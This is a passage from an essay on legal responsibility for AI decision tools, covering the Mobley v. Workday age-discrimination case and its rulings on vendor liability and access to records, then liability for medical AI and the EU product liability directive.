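Workday first argued that it only sells software. US discrimination laws cover employers and "any agent" of an employer, and in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be such an agent. She had asked its lawyer to imagine a vendor whose tool secretly screened out everyone who had attended a historically Black college. The employers couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination because they wouldn't know about the screening, so it seemed that nobody would be liable unless the law also covered the vendor.

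This is a gap in legal responsibility, but not the kind Matthias described, because the imagined vendor knows what it is doing. Judge Lin closed it by looking at the job the employers had allegedly delegated, which was rejecting applicants or moving them forward. She saw no reason to treat software differently from a person doing that job. Employers can't escape liability by delegating the job, so an employer and its vendor could both be liable.

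She dismissed the claims that Workday meant to discriminate, because Mobley had not alleged facts to support them. The claims she allowed to proceed allege *disparate impact*, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. Mobley must show that the disparity exists and that the software caused it, but not that anyone intended it, so the case largely avoids the question of blame.

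### The vendor's AI and the employer's criteria

Most software vendors are not their customers' agents. In Judge Lin's example, an employer that sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40 can't blame the company that made the spreadsheet software.

She made the same distinction in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), which let other people aged 40 and over join the age claim. To qualify, they must have applied through Workday since September 2020, and its AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened them without recommending them. People whom the software screened only on criteria the employer chose can't join.

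The line is harder to apply when the scores and the employer's settings both affect who is considered. In an invented example, the software rates 60% of younger applicants and 54% of older ones "good" or better, including 20% of younger applicants and 12% of older ones it rates "strong". An employer that reads every application rated "good" or better considers older applicants at 0.9 times the rate of younger ones. If it reads only those rated "strong", the ratio falls to 0.6. Neither the vendor's scores nor the employer's cut-off alone accounts for the lower ratio. Judge Lin left open how far employers' preferences might explain any disparity.

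In June 2026 Judge Lin let claims under California law go ahead, along with a claim that the software uses signs of disability such as gaps in employment. Workday replied that its technology "looks only at job qualifications" (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The age claim may be less secure than the others. Workday argues that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, and cites two appeals courts elsewhere in the country. Judge Lin disagreed and refused to let the company appeal that point immediately (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

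### Who has the records

To prove a disparity, the plaintiffs need data on many applicants. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday had no legal right to obtain this data on demand. But some of the outside organisations the plaintiffs had subpoenaed had told them to get the data from Workday.

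The data is stored on Workday's servers, so the court then considered whether Workday possessed it anyway. In July it decided that Workday did not, because the employers' accounts are separate and password-protected and Workday's contracts bar it from freely opening them. The source for this is a consultant's article, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026).

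Judge Beeler also ruled that Workday could withhold its bias tests of Candidate Skills Match, a feature that rates how well an applicant's skills fit a job. Workday's lawyers had selected the test data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the tests. The plaintiffs objected that Workday advertised its testing in a public fact sheet. According to *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* by Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, the objection failed because Workday had not argued in court that its tools were unbiased. The firm calls the ruling a roadmap for other companies. Judge Lin left the ruling in place.

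Some companies might test less if they had to reveal the results, and a private test can still lead a company to fix a fault. But applicants and employers have no good reason to trust a product because of tests they can't see.

| Record | Who has it | What the court has decided |
|---|---|---|
| Which employers turned on the AI features | Workday | Workday must give a list to an outside administrator |
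| Applicant data | Employers, in accounts on Workday's servers | Workday doesn't have to produce it |
| Workday's bias tests | Workday | Privileged |
| Figures on Workday's own workforce | Workday | Workday must produce them, since it uses the same tools |

HR Dive reported the first of these arrangements, which lets the administrator check who is eligible to join the age claim. Applicants generally can't tell whether an employer had turned on the features.

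Splitting up the records makes bias harder to detect even if everyone is honest. Suppose each employer has 200 younger and 200 older applicants, and the software recommends 15% of the younger ones and 12% of the older ones. At a single employer, the margin of error on that three-point gap is about 6.7 points, so it could easily be chance. Combining the records of 112 such employers would cut the margin to about 0.6 points and make the gap clear. But each employer sees only its own applicants, and Workday's contracts keep Workday from freely combining the employers' records.

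The companies could change this in their contracts. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) notes that the ruling on applicant data depended almost entirely on the wording of Workday's contract, and advises employers to negotiate for access to their scoring data and the vendor's bias tests. Strydom adds that employers may never have written down why they chose their settings, though they would need to explain those choices if the settings caused a disparity.

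On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to reject the proposed class action and break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claims. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained doesn't include it. These gaps in the evidence may defeat the lawsuit, but they are weak evidence that the software is fair, because they partly depend on who can get the records.

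Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had turned on the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison shows little without separate rates for older and younger applicants, because most applications fail at any employer.

No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. Judge Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the age group, its members will have to pursue their claims individually, each with a record that proves as little as Mobley's.

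### Doctor, hospital or maker

An injured patient faces a similar choice of whom to sue. Suppose sepsis software gives a low risk score to a patient who then dies of sepsis. In the US, the doctor is generally liable if a competent doctor would have recognised the illness despite the score. The hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence and may also be liable for its own, for instance if it copied another hospital's alert threshold without checking it. The software's maker may be liable for a defective product or a missing warning, but US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

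The doctor is the easiest person to hold responsible, because courts have long experience of judging medical care. A doctor who follows unusual advice from AI risks liability if the patient is harmed, even if the software is right more often than doctors are. In 2019 Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen pointed out that this gives doctors a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway.

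A patient who sues the maker normally has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which is hard if nobody can follow how the software works. A new EU directive on product liability makes such claims easier to prove for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and doesn't require proof of carelessness. If the maker refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

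European patients may therefore find it easier to get compensation for a wrong diagnosis, even though they have little right to have a diagnosis explained. The directive does not help rejected job applicants, because it covers death, injury and damage to property or data, but not discrimination.
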